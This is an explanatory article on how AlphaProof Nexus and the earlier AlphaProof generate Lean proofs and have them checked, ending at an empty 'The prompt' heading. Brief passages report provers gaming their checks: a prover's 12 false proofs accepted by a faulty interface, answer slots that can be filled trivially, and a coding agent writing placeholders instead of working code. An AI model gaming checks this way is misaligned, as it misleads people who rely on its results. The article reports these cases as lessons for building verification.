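# How AlphaProof Nexus generates and checks Lean proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro

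## Lean proofs and what the compiler checks

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs of mathematical statements, including open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reports that the system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the proofs as code in the programming language Lean. The Lean compiler accepts the code or rejects it with an error message, which the model uses to revise the proof.

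A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it write prose, code and proofs. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with the software that carries out the model's proposed actions and controls the model's next input. In reinforcement learning, a program makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

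### Informal and formal proofs

Mathematicians usually write informal proofs, which mix ordinary language with formulas and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. Language models now write such proofs fluently, but according to Tsoukalas and colleagues, these proofs can contain subtle logical errors that only expensive expert review will find. An unnoticed mistake undermines every later step that depends on it, so the risk grows with the length of the task.

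That review takes considerable effort. First Proof, an initiative in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, released the results of its second round in June 2026. It gave ten problems to four AI systems, and about thirty expert referees graded the answers blind, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. The strongest system solved six of the ten problems, and the referees' grading was needed to identify which six.

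Human proofs have a milder form of the same problem. No researcher can verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

Every step of a formal proof is written in a language with exact rules, so a program can check the proof in place of a careful reader. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is one such language. Others include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Mizar. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization, and it takes so much work that few mathematicians have done it routinely. A language model that writes Lean directly does much of this work, and the compiler reports mistakes in its proof steps as errors.

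### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages, every value has a type. The value 7 is a number, "seven" is text, and the compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. Lean treats mathematical statements as types, and the values of each type are proofs of that statement. Proving a statement therefore means writing an expression of that type, which Lean users call a term. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* introduces the notation t : p, which means "t is a proof of p", just as 7 : Nat means "7 is a natural number".

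Logical words then correspond to programming constructions. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. A proof of "p and q" works like a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. The statement False has no proofs. Checking a proof means checking a type, which is mechanical. Logicians call this match between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

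Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. A long, ugly proof establishes a theorem as well as an elegant one, which helps a program that finds proofs by trial and error.

Most people write long proofs using tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build the proof term, rather than writing the term by hand. While Lean runs the tactics, it keeps a list of goals, each consisting of a statement that still needs a proof and the assumptions available at that point. According to Lean's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new goals. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

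### A small theorem, step by step

Take the statement that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. In Lean it can begin like this:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

Prop is the type of all statements, and ∧ means "and". The first line therefore introduces two arbitrary statements p and q, assumes a proof h of p ∧ q, and claims q ∧ p. The word "by" announces that tactics follow. The only tactic here is sorry, a placeholder that closes the goal without proving it. Lean compiles the file and attaches a warning that the declaration uses sorry. The goal under the placeholder is this, with the statement to prove after the symbol ⊢:

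```
p q : Prop
h : p ∧ q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

Now suppose that someone replaces the placeholder with two tactics, and that the last one is wrong:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h.left
```

And.intro is the rule that makes a proof of a conjunction out of proofs of its two halves. Applying it splits the goal into two, ⊢ q and then ⊢ p. The next tactic, exact, offers a finished proof for the goal at the head of the list, which is q. But h.left is the left half of h, and that is a proof of p. Lean rejects the file:

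```
Type mismatch
  h.left
has type
  p
but is expected to have type
  q
```

The wording is standard. *Notes on Lean* shows it for a cruder mistake, the pair (0, 0) in a place where a single number belongs. The message identifies the faulty expression, what that expression proves and what the goal requires, and in this case that is enough to work out the repair:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
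  apply And.intro
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

Two goals are open after the first tactic, one after the second and none after the third. Without the last line, Lean would report an error with the remaining goal, ⊢ p. The tactics build the term And.intro h.right h.left, which is the proof.

### Why sorry compiles, and what it is good for

The version with sorry compiled, but so does this:

```
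theorem nonsense : 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and sorry uses an axiom named sorryAx, which supplies a member of any type. Since statements are types, sorryAx supplies a "proof" of any statement, true or false. Lean's *Axioms* says that it should not occur in finished proofs for this reason. Lean tracks the axioms that each theorem depends on, and the command `#print axioms and_flip` lists them for the example. The list contains sorryAx for the first version, while Lean reports that the finished version depends on no axioms. The list also includes axioms used by any earlier theorem that the proof relies on, so a sorry in a helper lemma still appears as sorryAx.

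The placeholder is useful because Lean checks everything around it. Here is the same theorem as a plan:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  have hq : q := by sorry
  have hp : p := by sorry
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

The tactic "have" states an intermediate claim, which later lines may use. This file compiles and its last line contains no placeholder, so Lean has confirmed that the two claims together imply the theorem. If that line had combined them in the wrong order, Lean would have rejected the plan before anyone spent time on its parts. Two smaller problems remain, and different people or programs can work on them separately.

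Human projects already divide their work in this way. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University designed a map of the formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, and volunteers proved its pieces at weekends. In June 2025, participants in a workshop at the Simons Foundation spent five eight-hour days on the remaining goals.

Tsoukalas and colleagues call a Lean file a proof sketch if its target theorem has `sorry` in place of a proof. Nexus takes a proof sketch as input, and the model edits it until no `sorry` remains. A sketch that compiles may still be worthless as a plan. A claim left as `sorry` can be false, and therefore impossible to prove. A sketch can also move the whole difficulty into another unproved claim. For example, a sketch that claims q ∧ p by `sorry` and then uses that claim to prove q ∧ p compiles without error, but q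 ∧ p is still unproved.

### The kernel, the axioms and Mathlib

To check a proof, Lean first translates the code people write, including tactics, into a much simpler core language. A small program called the kernel then checks the resulting term. When people say "the Lean compiler" accepted a proof, they usually mean the whole process ran without errors.

The system's trustworthiness depends on the kernel, which only checks terms. Tactics can be large, complicated programs with bugs, and any user can write new ones. A faulty tactic may build a faulty term, but the kernel will reject it, so the result is normally just a confusing error message. This also makes it reasonable to accept proofs from a language model, since the kernel's check does not depend on the author's reliability.

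The kernel itself could contain a mistake. Its core language is simple enough that several other programmers have written their own checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs these checkers on a 112-million-line export of Lean's main library. Several accept all of it, the fastest in about a minute.

Everything the kernel accepts is relative to the axioms in use. Lean's logic has three that working mathematicians rely on:

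- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Quot.sound: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal in the grouped version.
- Classical.choice: one may pick a member from any type that has one. Lean derives from this the classical principle that every statement is either true or false.

Users can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent. Anyone who declares False as an axiom can prove 2 = 5 in one line. A careful reader therefore checks which axioms a proof uses as well as whether it compiles.

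Few proofs start from the axioms alone. A new Lean proof can import definitions and cite theorems from Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics already formalized in Lean. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* reports 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors. Mathlib's coverage affects what an automated prover can attempt. Jana and colleagues point out that research papers often use concepts Mathlib lacks. Somebody has to define those concepts in Lean before a theorem about them can be stated.

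### The statement as written

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The Lean guide to validating proofs separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. A misformalization is a Lean statement that differs in meaning from the mathematics it was supposed to express.

Small slips can change the meaning of a statement when it is translated into Lean. For example, the equation (n − 1) + 1 = n fails for n = 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative members, because Lean sets 0 − 1 equal to 0. A translator who overlooks this convention can turn a true statement into a false one. The opposite slip, which makes a statement trivially provable, is more dangerous when a machine is looking for proofs. If a conjecture concerns primes greater than 2 and the translator mistakenly adds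 the assumption that they are even, no such primes exist. Since anything follows from contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a short proof of any conclusion about them. That proof is correct, but it leaves the original conjecture open.

Machine translation makes such errors very often. Jana and colleagues cite results from ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples, on which the best agent produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of the statements, but only 11.2% matched the original in meaning. These figures measure AI translation, not how often human experts make mistakes, but they show that successful compilation is weak evidence of correct meaning. A person or another fallible model must still judge whether a Lean statement means the same as an ordinary sentence.

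The person who judges a Lean statement has much less to check than a referee does. A statement may take a few lines and its proof hundreds, and a reader who trusts the kernel needs to study only the statement and the definitions behind it. Nexus includes a validator that rejects a proof if the model has unsafely changed the statement, but it doesn't check whether the original statement is right. People must also decide whether a result is worth having, because Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35 as readily as any other theorem, as Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation article.

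## AlphaProof in 2024: a prover trained by reinforcement learning

AlphaProof is an earlier DeepMind system that builds Lean proofs one tactic at a time. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Two of the four versions of Nexus still use it to fill in parts of longer proofs. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta, Laurent Sartran and colleagues published the method in *Nature* on 12 November 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025).

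Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model coupled with AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof learns from whether Lean accepts or rejects a proof, a result as clear as the outcome of the games AlphaZero learns from.

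Before AlphaProof, Meta's 2022 system HyperTree Proof Search already searched through possible tactics and retrained its model on the proofs it found. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) treats AlphaProof as an extension of that design.

### The network and its first training

AlphaProof's tactics come from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports 3 billion parameters. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives 30 billion, which is probably a misprint.

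The network takes a state, meaning the open goals of a Lean proof, and outputs a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each tactic the prover might try next. The value estimates how many more tactics are needed to finish the proof, written as a negative number. A value of −2 means that about two tactics are missing, while −40 means a long proof or a dead end.

DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then trained the network further, a step called fine-tuning, on about 300,000 examples. Each example paired a Lean state from a human-written proof with the tactic the author used there. After this stage, the network could imitate the steps people commonly take when writing Lean.

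Imitating human proofs could not improve the prover much further, because people have written so few proofs in Lean. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built an open prover modelled on AlphaProof and extracted 287,000 proof steps from Mathlib for the same kind of fine-tuning. The similar count suggests that AlphaProof's 300,000 pairs were nearly all that could be extracted from Mathlib.

### Eighty million practice statements

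Reinforcement learning needs problems but not their solutions. Lean statements were also scarce, so DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *AI for Mathematics*, each fine-tuning example contained an informal statement, written reasoning about how to formalize it, and the Lean statement. The model then translated about one million informal problems into 80 million Lean statements without proofs, an average of about 80 versions of each problem.

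Many of these translations probably changed the meaning of the problem. This does little harm in training because, as Chen and Jiang point out, a mistranslated problem is still a well-formed mathematical statement that the system can practise on. AlphaProof also tries to disprove each statement, which in Lean means proving its negation, so if a translation error makes a true statement false, the system can still look for a proof of the negation.

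Kripner and Straka cite 100,000 TPU-days for the translation, compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning that used the translated statements. A TPU-day is one day of work by a TPU, a Google chip for machine learning.

### How the search works

AlphaProof treats a proof as a single-player game in which each move is a tactic. The search discards a move if Lean reports an error, and the game ends when no goals remain.

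Some tactics split a goal into several new goals, all of which need proofs. When there is a choice between tactics, only one needs to succeed. The following tree shows both situations for the goal q ∧ (r ∨ p), given a proof h of p ∧ q, where ∨ means "or". The tactic `constructor` splits a conjunction into its two halves, and `left` and `right` choose which side of an "or" to prove.

```
h : p ∧ q  ⊢  q ∧ (r ∨ p)
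└─ constructor               both goals below need a proof
   ├─ ⊢ q
   │  ├─ exact h.left        error: discarded
   │  └─ exact h.right       proved
   └─ ⊢ r ∨ p                one successful tactic is enough
      ├─ left
      │  └─ ⊢ r              nothing is known about r: dead end
      └─ right
         └─ ⊢ p
            └─ exact h.left  proved
```

Computer scientists call this an AND-OR tree. The dead end at r does not matter, because `right` is another way to prove r ∨ p. A dead end at q would have made the `constructor` attempt fail.

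Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, but where a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. The proof above contains four tactics. Its longest branch runs through `constructor`, `right` and `exact h.left`, so its score is −3. A perfect value estimate would be −1 for the goal q and −2 for the goal r ∨ p. Chen and Jiang explain that the search first explores the goal with the lowest estimate, here r ∨ p, because the hardest goal determines the score of the whole proof. This order also avoids wasting work on the easy goal if the hard one has no proof.

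Separating the goals also lets the search work on them in any order and at the same time. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Splitting each number into the cases "zero" and "one more than some number" produces four goals. A prover that works through Lean's list in order cannot start on the fourth until it has closed the other three. Separation also allows a single proof to serve two routes that lead to the same goal.

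Some goals cannot be proved independently. For example, one way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number m such that 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Lean lets the prover leave m undecided at first, but the two goals then depend on each other, since choosing m = 7 makes the first true and the second false. Kripner and Straka's prover keeps such linked goals together in one state.

Real search trees are far too large to explore completely. A chess position usually allows a few dozen moves, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited because a tactic can contain any formula. AlphaProof therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree in many small rounds. Each round starts at the theorem and follows promising tactics to a state that the search has not yet expanded. The network proposes several tactics there, Lean runs them, and the network estimates the value of the resulting states. The search then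 uses these estimates to update the averages back along the path.

To choose which tactic to follow at each state, AlphaProof uses a formula similar to AlphaZero's:

```
score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)
```

Q is the average value found so far below the tactic in the search tree, and P is the probability that the policy assigned to the tactic. N is the number of visits to the state, and n is the number of those visits on which the search chose this tactic. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for tactics that have a high probability but few tries.

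Suppose a state has been visited 100 times, c = 1, and Q ranges from 0 to 1. A tactic with Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 80 visits scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. A tactic with Q = 0.4, P = 0.2 and 5 visits scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 10/6, or about 0.73, so the search tries it next. Its bonus shrinks with each further visit, so the search soon stops choosing it unless its results improve.

AlphaProof runs a single search for each theorem, rather than committing to a move and searching again from the new position, as AlphaZero does in games. Kripner and Straka explain that this is why AlphaProof can sample new tactics at states it has already expanded. Otherwise, a poor first selection of tactics near the top of the tree could exclude every proof.

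### Training on its own proofs

The main training ran for several weeks before the 2024 Olympiad. A scheduling program distributed statements from the collection to many copies of the prover, which searched for proofs and disproofs. Whenever a search succeeded, the steps of the proof became new training data. This training made the policy more likely to propose tactics that had worked, and it brought the value estimates closer to the actual number of steps remaining. The improved network then guided the next searches, which could succeed on harder statements.

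The choice of statements matters in such a loop because the prover gains little from a statement that it always proves, and a failed search yields no proof to learn from. According to Chen and Jiang, the scheduler favoured statements that the prover had not yet solved or solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches for those it had failed to prove in several attempts. Kripner and Straka's scheduler gives less weight to theorems that their prover has repeatedly proved or has never proved, so the prover practises mostly on theorems it can prove only some of the time.

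Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including mistakes that the checker overlooks. Kripner and Straka ran into this problem when an early version of the interface between their prover and Lean did not pass the results of individual tactics to the kernel. The prover found 12 incorrect proofs that the interface accepted. They print one example, which Lean rejects when it compiles the complete proof. They changed the interface to check each step and now also verify every finished proof separately.

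### Test-time reinforcement learning

A well-trained prover can fail to solve a hard Olympiad problem even after as much search as is practical. Training further on that problem alone would not help, because the prover has no proof of it to learn from. AlphaProof therefore uses test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the prover on the problem together with related ones, some of them easier.

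A language model first writes many variants of the target problem. Chen and Jiang list simplified versions, generalizations, analogous problems and versions with slightly different assumptions. AlphaProof then repeats its training loop on the variants and the target, starting from the network that the main training produced. Proofs of the easier variants improve the network on this kind of problem, and the improved network can then prove harder variants and perhaps the target.

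Problem 1 of the 2024 Olympiad shows why this can work. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. A natural variant assumes that α is itself an integer. The sum for n = 2 is then 3α, which is a multiple of 2 only if α is even. Another variant assumes that α lies strictly between 0 and 1. At the first n for which nα reaches 1, the sum is exactly 1, and n does not divide 1 because n is at least 2. These variants are illustrations, and DeepMind's may have looked different, but both arguments are useful for the original problem. Adding an even integer to α changes the sum by a multiple of n, so it is enough to study values of α from −1 to 1.

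The method takes a lot of compute because the system has to train again for each new problem. Kripner and Straka cite 500 TPU-days per problem. For the 244 test problems of MiniF2F, a benchmark drawn mainly from school competitions, that amounts to 122,000 TPU-days, 1.5 times as much as the main reinforcement learning used. At the Olympiad, AlphaProof applied the method to the contest problems and took up to three days to solve them.

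### The 2024 Olympiad result

People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. For geometry, DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, which does not work in Lean. Chen and Jiang attribute this division to Mathlib's weak coverage of Olympiad-style plane geometry.

| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
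| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither system | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither system | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

The total was 28 of 42 points, the top of the silver-medal range. Gold required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The mathematician Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, graded the solutions under the contest's rules. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year.

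The systems had more time than the students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours each. Google DeepMind reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement, so the long times were AlphaProof's. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked on the Lean community's forum whether anyone could claim a silver medal after three days on one problem, and added that students would also have solved more with that much time. The score therefore compares the quality of the solutions but is a poor measure of speed.

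The three problems AlphaProof solved all asked for an answer as well as a proof. DeepMind's Eric Wieser confirmed in the same discussion, *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), that the system received a Lean statement with a gap where the answer belonged. A reader in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) later quoted the *Nature* paper on how the system filled the gap. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. The candidates included the correct answer for every problem that needed one, including Problem 5, which AlphaProof could not prove.

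The resulting proofs are valid but strange. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works on Mathlib, noticed that the solution to Problem 2 opens with a proof by induction on the number 12. Induction normally proves a statement for all natural numbers by showing that it holds for the first one and that, if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Here the first case contains the entire argument, and the second step is trivial. Kim Morrison, another mathematician in the discussion, took the odd style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from attempting proofs in Lean than from reading human proofs. DeepMind's Lean experts added explanatory comments to the published proofs.

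This is partly because the scoring rule penalizes the number of tactics on the longest branch, but not how hard they are for a person to understand. The search can also leave in steps that do nothing. Kripner and Straka wrote a program that removes redundant tactics. It cut one proof from thirty tactics to three, and in one training run it shortened 59% of their prover's proofs with more than one tactic.

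Several systems have since solved competition problems of this kind. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report a gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 model passed the gold threshold on the same contest. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover that also reached gold level, using a tree search similar to AlphaProof's along with a geometry solver.

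Mathematicians disagreed in 2024 about what AlphaProof meant for research. Buzzard was sceptical because Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques, while Lean still lacked the definitions needed to state the interesting conjectures in his own field. Nature Asia reports that the AlphaProof team acknowledged limits on other kinds of difficult problem. Morrison expected useful applications sooner. Researchers often find a smaller statement that looks true and would help with a larger problem, and she thought a machine that could prove even some of these would be useful, even if no one could read the proofs. AlphaProof has a similar task in Nexus, where Gemini writes the larger argument and can send it individual goals to prove.

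## The basic loop: Gemini 3.1 Pro writes, Lean answers, Gemini revises

The simplest version of Nexus consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Lean compiler and a short program that passes text between them. Tsoukalas and colleagues call it agent A, or the basic agent. Agent B adds AlphaProof, agent C adds an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs, and agent D adds both. Agent D solved nine Erdős problems in DeepMind's main run on open problems, and agent A later solved the same nine. All four agents use the same cycle of writing, compiling and revising.

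### The input file

The agent starts from a proof sketch in which comments mark the parts it may edit. It may change any code between EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, so it can write the proof there and add definitions and helper lemmas. It may also choose the value between EVOLVE-VALUE-START and EVOLVE-VALUE-END. It must leave everything else unchanged, including the rest of the theorem's statement.

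Tsoukalas and colleagues use Erdős problem 125 as their example. Take the natural numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10. Then take the numbers with the same property in base 4, which begin 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. Now add every number in the first set to every number in the second. Every number up to 61 is such a sum, but 62 and 63 are not. The problem asks whether the sums have positive density, which roughly means that they keep making up a real share of all numbers, however far one counts. A simplified version of the file looks like this:

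```
def A : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ Nat.digits 3 n, d ≤ 1}
def B : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ Nat.digits 4 n, d ≤ 1}

-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- room for helper definitions and lemmas
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      sorry
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ) ↔ (A + B).HasPosDensity := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". The first `sorry` stands for the missing answer and the second for the missing proof. Whoever translated the problem did not know the answer, so they left a slot for it. With True in the slot, the theorem is that the sums have positive density, and with False, that they do not. The agent has to pick one and prove the resulting statement, but it can switch if its attempts keep failing. Unlike at the 2024 Olympiad, the same model chooses the answer and writes the proof.

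The slot comes from Formal Conjectures, an open collection of problems stated in Lean. DeepMind took the 353 Erdős problems from this collection. Under the collection's default setting, Lean treats an unfilled yes-or-no slot as True.

Lean cannot check whether the slot holds a real answer. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, gives the example of the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The slot should hold a number such as 5. But an agent could also fill it with the Lean expression for "the smallest number of colours that works", and Lean would accept a one-line proof that this number equals itself. Problem 125 has the same loophole, because an agent could fill the slot with the problem's own statement and prove that the statement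 is equivalent to itself. Google DeepMind's *FormalConjectures.Util.Answer*, the documentation of the slot, therefore leaves the judgement to human mathematicians.

### One episode

An episode is one conversation between Gemini and the program that runs the loop. The program first sends the instructions and the current file. The model works on the problem in ordinary language and then makes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that the program can carry out. Agent A's only editing tool is search-and-replace, so each call contains a passage to find in the file and its replacement. The program makes the change, Lean compiles the file, and the program returns any errors to the model as the next message. The conversation continues until the model stops sending edits.

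A small invented example shows the cycle. The target theorem is that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n:

```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry
```

The informal argument is that one of two neighbouring numbers must be even, which makes their product even. In its first edit, the model replaces `sorry` with a plan:

```
  have h : Even n ∨ Even (n + 1) := by
    sorry
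  rcases h with h | h
  · exact h.mul_right (n + 1)
  · exact h.mul_right n
```

The tactic `rcases` splits the proof into the two cases, and `mul_right` is a Mathlib theorem that an even number stays even after multiplication on the right. Lean accepts the first case and rejects the second:

```
Type mismatch
  h.mul_right n
has type
  Even ((n + 1) * n)
but is expected to have type
  Even (n * (n + 1))
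```

The factors are in the wrong order. The second edit changes `mul_right n` to `mul_left n`, and the file compiles with a warning about the remaining `sorry`. A third edit replaces that placeholder with a proof:

```
    rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with hn | hn
    · exact Or.inl hn
    · exact Or.inr (hn.add_odd odd_one)
```

Real episodes can be much longer. Agent D's limit is 90 edits per episode, for instance.

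Search-and-replace saves a lot of output because Lean proofs of hard problems are long. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code to Lean and solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Their longest proof had 3,263 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. If a model had to rewrite a file of that size to correct one line, nearly all its output would be copied text, and it might introduce new mistakes.

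Claude Code also had tools for searching Mathlib and for requesting informal proofs from other models. Agent A has neither, so Gemini relies largely on its training for which theorems exist and what they are called. If it gets a name wrong, Lean returns an unknown-name error, and Gemini can try another.

Press summaries are often unclear about how much the model writes at a time. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a model that generates proof steps, each of which the compiler checks. That description would fit AlphaProof, which tries one tactic at a time. SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026), which covered the paper's publication in *Science* on 8 October, mentions only "verification processes".

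Gemini edits whole passages, so a single edit can introduce a definition, state three lemmas and prove two of them. Lean then compiles the complete file and usually continues past an error, so the model may receive several messages at once about different parts of the argument. If an intermediate claim turns out to be false, Gemini can repair the plan by changing the claim and adjusting the lines that use it, while a tactic prover can only leave that branch and try another.

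Lean runs in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, because compiling a Lean file can execute code and the model might write something harmful.

### How an episode ends

When the model stops editing, the program validates the file with SafeVerify, a separate tool that compares the result with the original theorem and looks for tricks such as added axioms. What happens next depends on the outcome:

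- If the file is valid and contains no `sorry`, the proof is complete and the program returns it.
- If the file is valid but still contains `sorry`, it becomes the starting point of the next episode, together with any notes that the model wrote in it as comments.
- If the file fails validation, the program discards it and goes back to the sketch from which the episode started.

In the example above, an episode that stopped after the first edit would lose all its work, even though only one line was wrong. If it stopped after the second edit, it would keep a correct plan with one claim still unproved. The third edit would end the search.

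In short form, the published pseudocode amounts to this:

```
sketch = input file
while budget remains and sketch contains sorry:
    draft = sketch
    start a new conversation with Gemini about draft
    while Gemini sends an edit:
        apply the edit to draft
        compile draft and return the result to Gemini
    if draft passes validation:
        sketch = draft
return sketch
```

The loop does not compare the new sketch with the old one. A valid draft replaces the old sketch even if the model has deleted a useful lemma or swapped one open goal for three harder ones. The sketch can therefore get worse from one episode to the next, and Agent A keeps no earlier versions to return to.

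Tsoukalas and colleagues tested a reduced version of agent D with only one prover subagent. At each episode, the subagent chose its starting sketch from a database instead of continuing from its last file, and it did worse than the basic setup. They concluded that such a database is useful mainly for coordinating subagents that work at the same time. The results varied a lot between runs, so this evidence is tentative.

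### The Ralph loop

Programmers call this arrangement a Ralph loop. The name comes from Geoffrey Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), a blog post about a way to write software with a coding agent. Ralph Wiggum is a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. According to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, Huntley was showing the technique to other programmers in June 2025, published the post in July, and saw it go viral in the last weeks of the year. In its purest form it is one line for the command shell Bash:

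```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The command sends the same instruction file to Claude Code, waits for it to finish, and repeats this indefinitely. Each round begins a new conversation, so the agent learns what earlier rounds achieved by reading the project's files, which include a to-do list and notes on why particular tests exist. Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED and advised giving the agent only one task per round.

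Huntley also stressed the need for "back pressure", meaning anything that automatically rejects bad code, such as a compiler, a type checker or a set of tests. These checks have to be strict, and also fast, because the agent needs many attempts. Huntley needed tests as well as a compiler because in most programming languages, code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, but a finished Lean proof doesn't need tests.

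Two of Huntley's problems have close counterparts in theorem proving. His agent tended to write placeholders instead of working code, which he blamed on training that rewards code for compiling, so he added a line in capital letters to his prompt to forbid it. Lean's counterpart to these placeholders is `sorry`, which the Nexus program always detects. Huntley also sometimes woke up to a project that no longer compiled and had to decide whether to rescue it or reset it to an earlier version, whereas Nexus always resets.

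Huntley expected the technique to bring a new project about 90% of the way to completion, with guidance from experienced engineers. A proof that is 90% complete leaves the problem open, but mathematicians who worked with DeepMind found unfinished sketches useful because they could focus on the remaining goals.

### Memory between episodes

Only the file carries over from one episode to the next. Gemini cannot access the previous conversation, so any idea it did not write into the file is lost, including ideas it considered and rejected.

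The main advantage is shorter conversations. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its work often gets worse well before the window is full. Huntley had about 170,000 tokens available and found that results declined as he used more of them. Liu and colleagues observed that very long contexts made their model worse at following instructions and focusing on one goal. On Putnam problem A5, their agent repeatedly got stuck on the same key lemma. They moved the lemma into a separate conversation that began with a hint from another model, GPT-5.2, and the agent eventually proved it there. Because of the hint, the shorter context may not fully explain the success.

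Starting a new episode also frees the model from its earlier reasoning. After fifty failed edits, the conversation is mostly attempts to make one idea work, and a model that predicts how text continues is likely to keep trying that idea. In a new episode, the model sees only what was kept from earlier ones.

The next episode can also rely on every lemma in the file that has a complete proof, because the program keeps only valid files. A summary of a conversation would not provide that guarantee.

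The notes are less reliable because Lean ignores comments. If the model writes that a lemma is false or that a remaining goal is routine, nothing checks the claim, and a mistaken note can mislead every later episode. The pseudocode also has no separate step for writing notes, so the model writes them only if it follows its instructions before it ends the conversation. When validation fails, the program deletes that episode's notes along with its code. The next episode then starts from the same file and may make the same mistake. It might avoid the mistake only because the model's output varies from run to run.

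Starting afresh also takes extra computing, because the model must read the whole file again and work out the state of the argument before it can continue. Huntley called the equivalent step in his own loop wasteful but accepted it. Long conversations take extra computing too, since the model processes the earlier messages again at every turn, although Google charges a separate rate for text that the model can read from a cache.

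### The prompt

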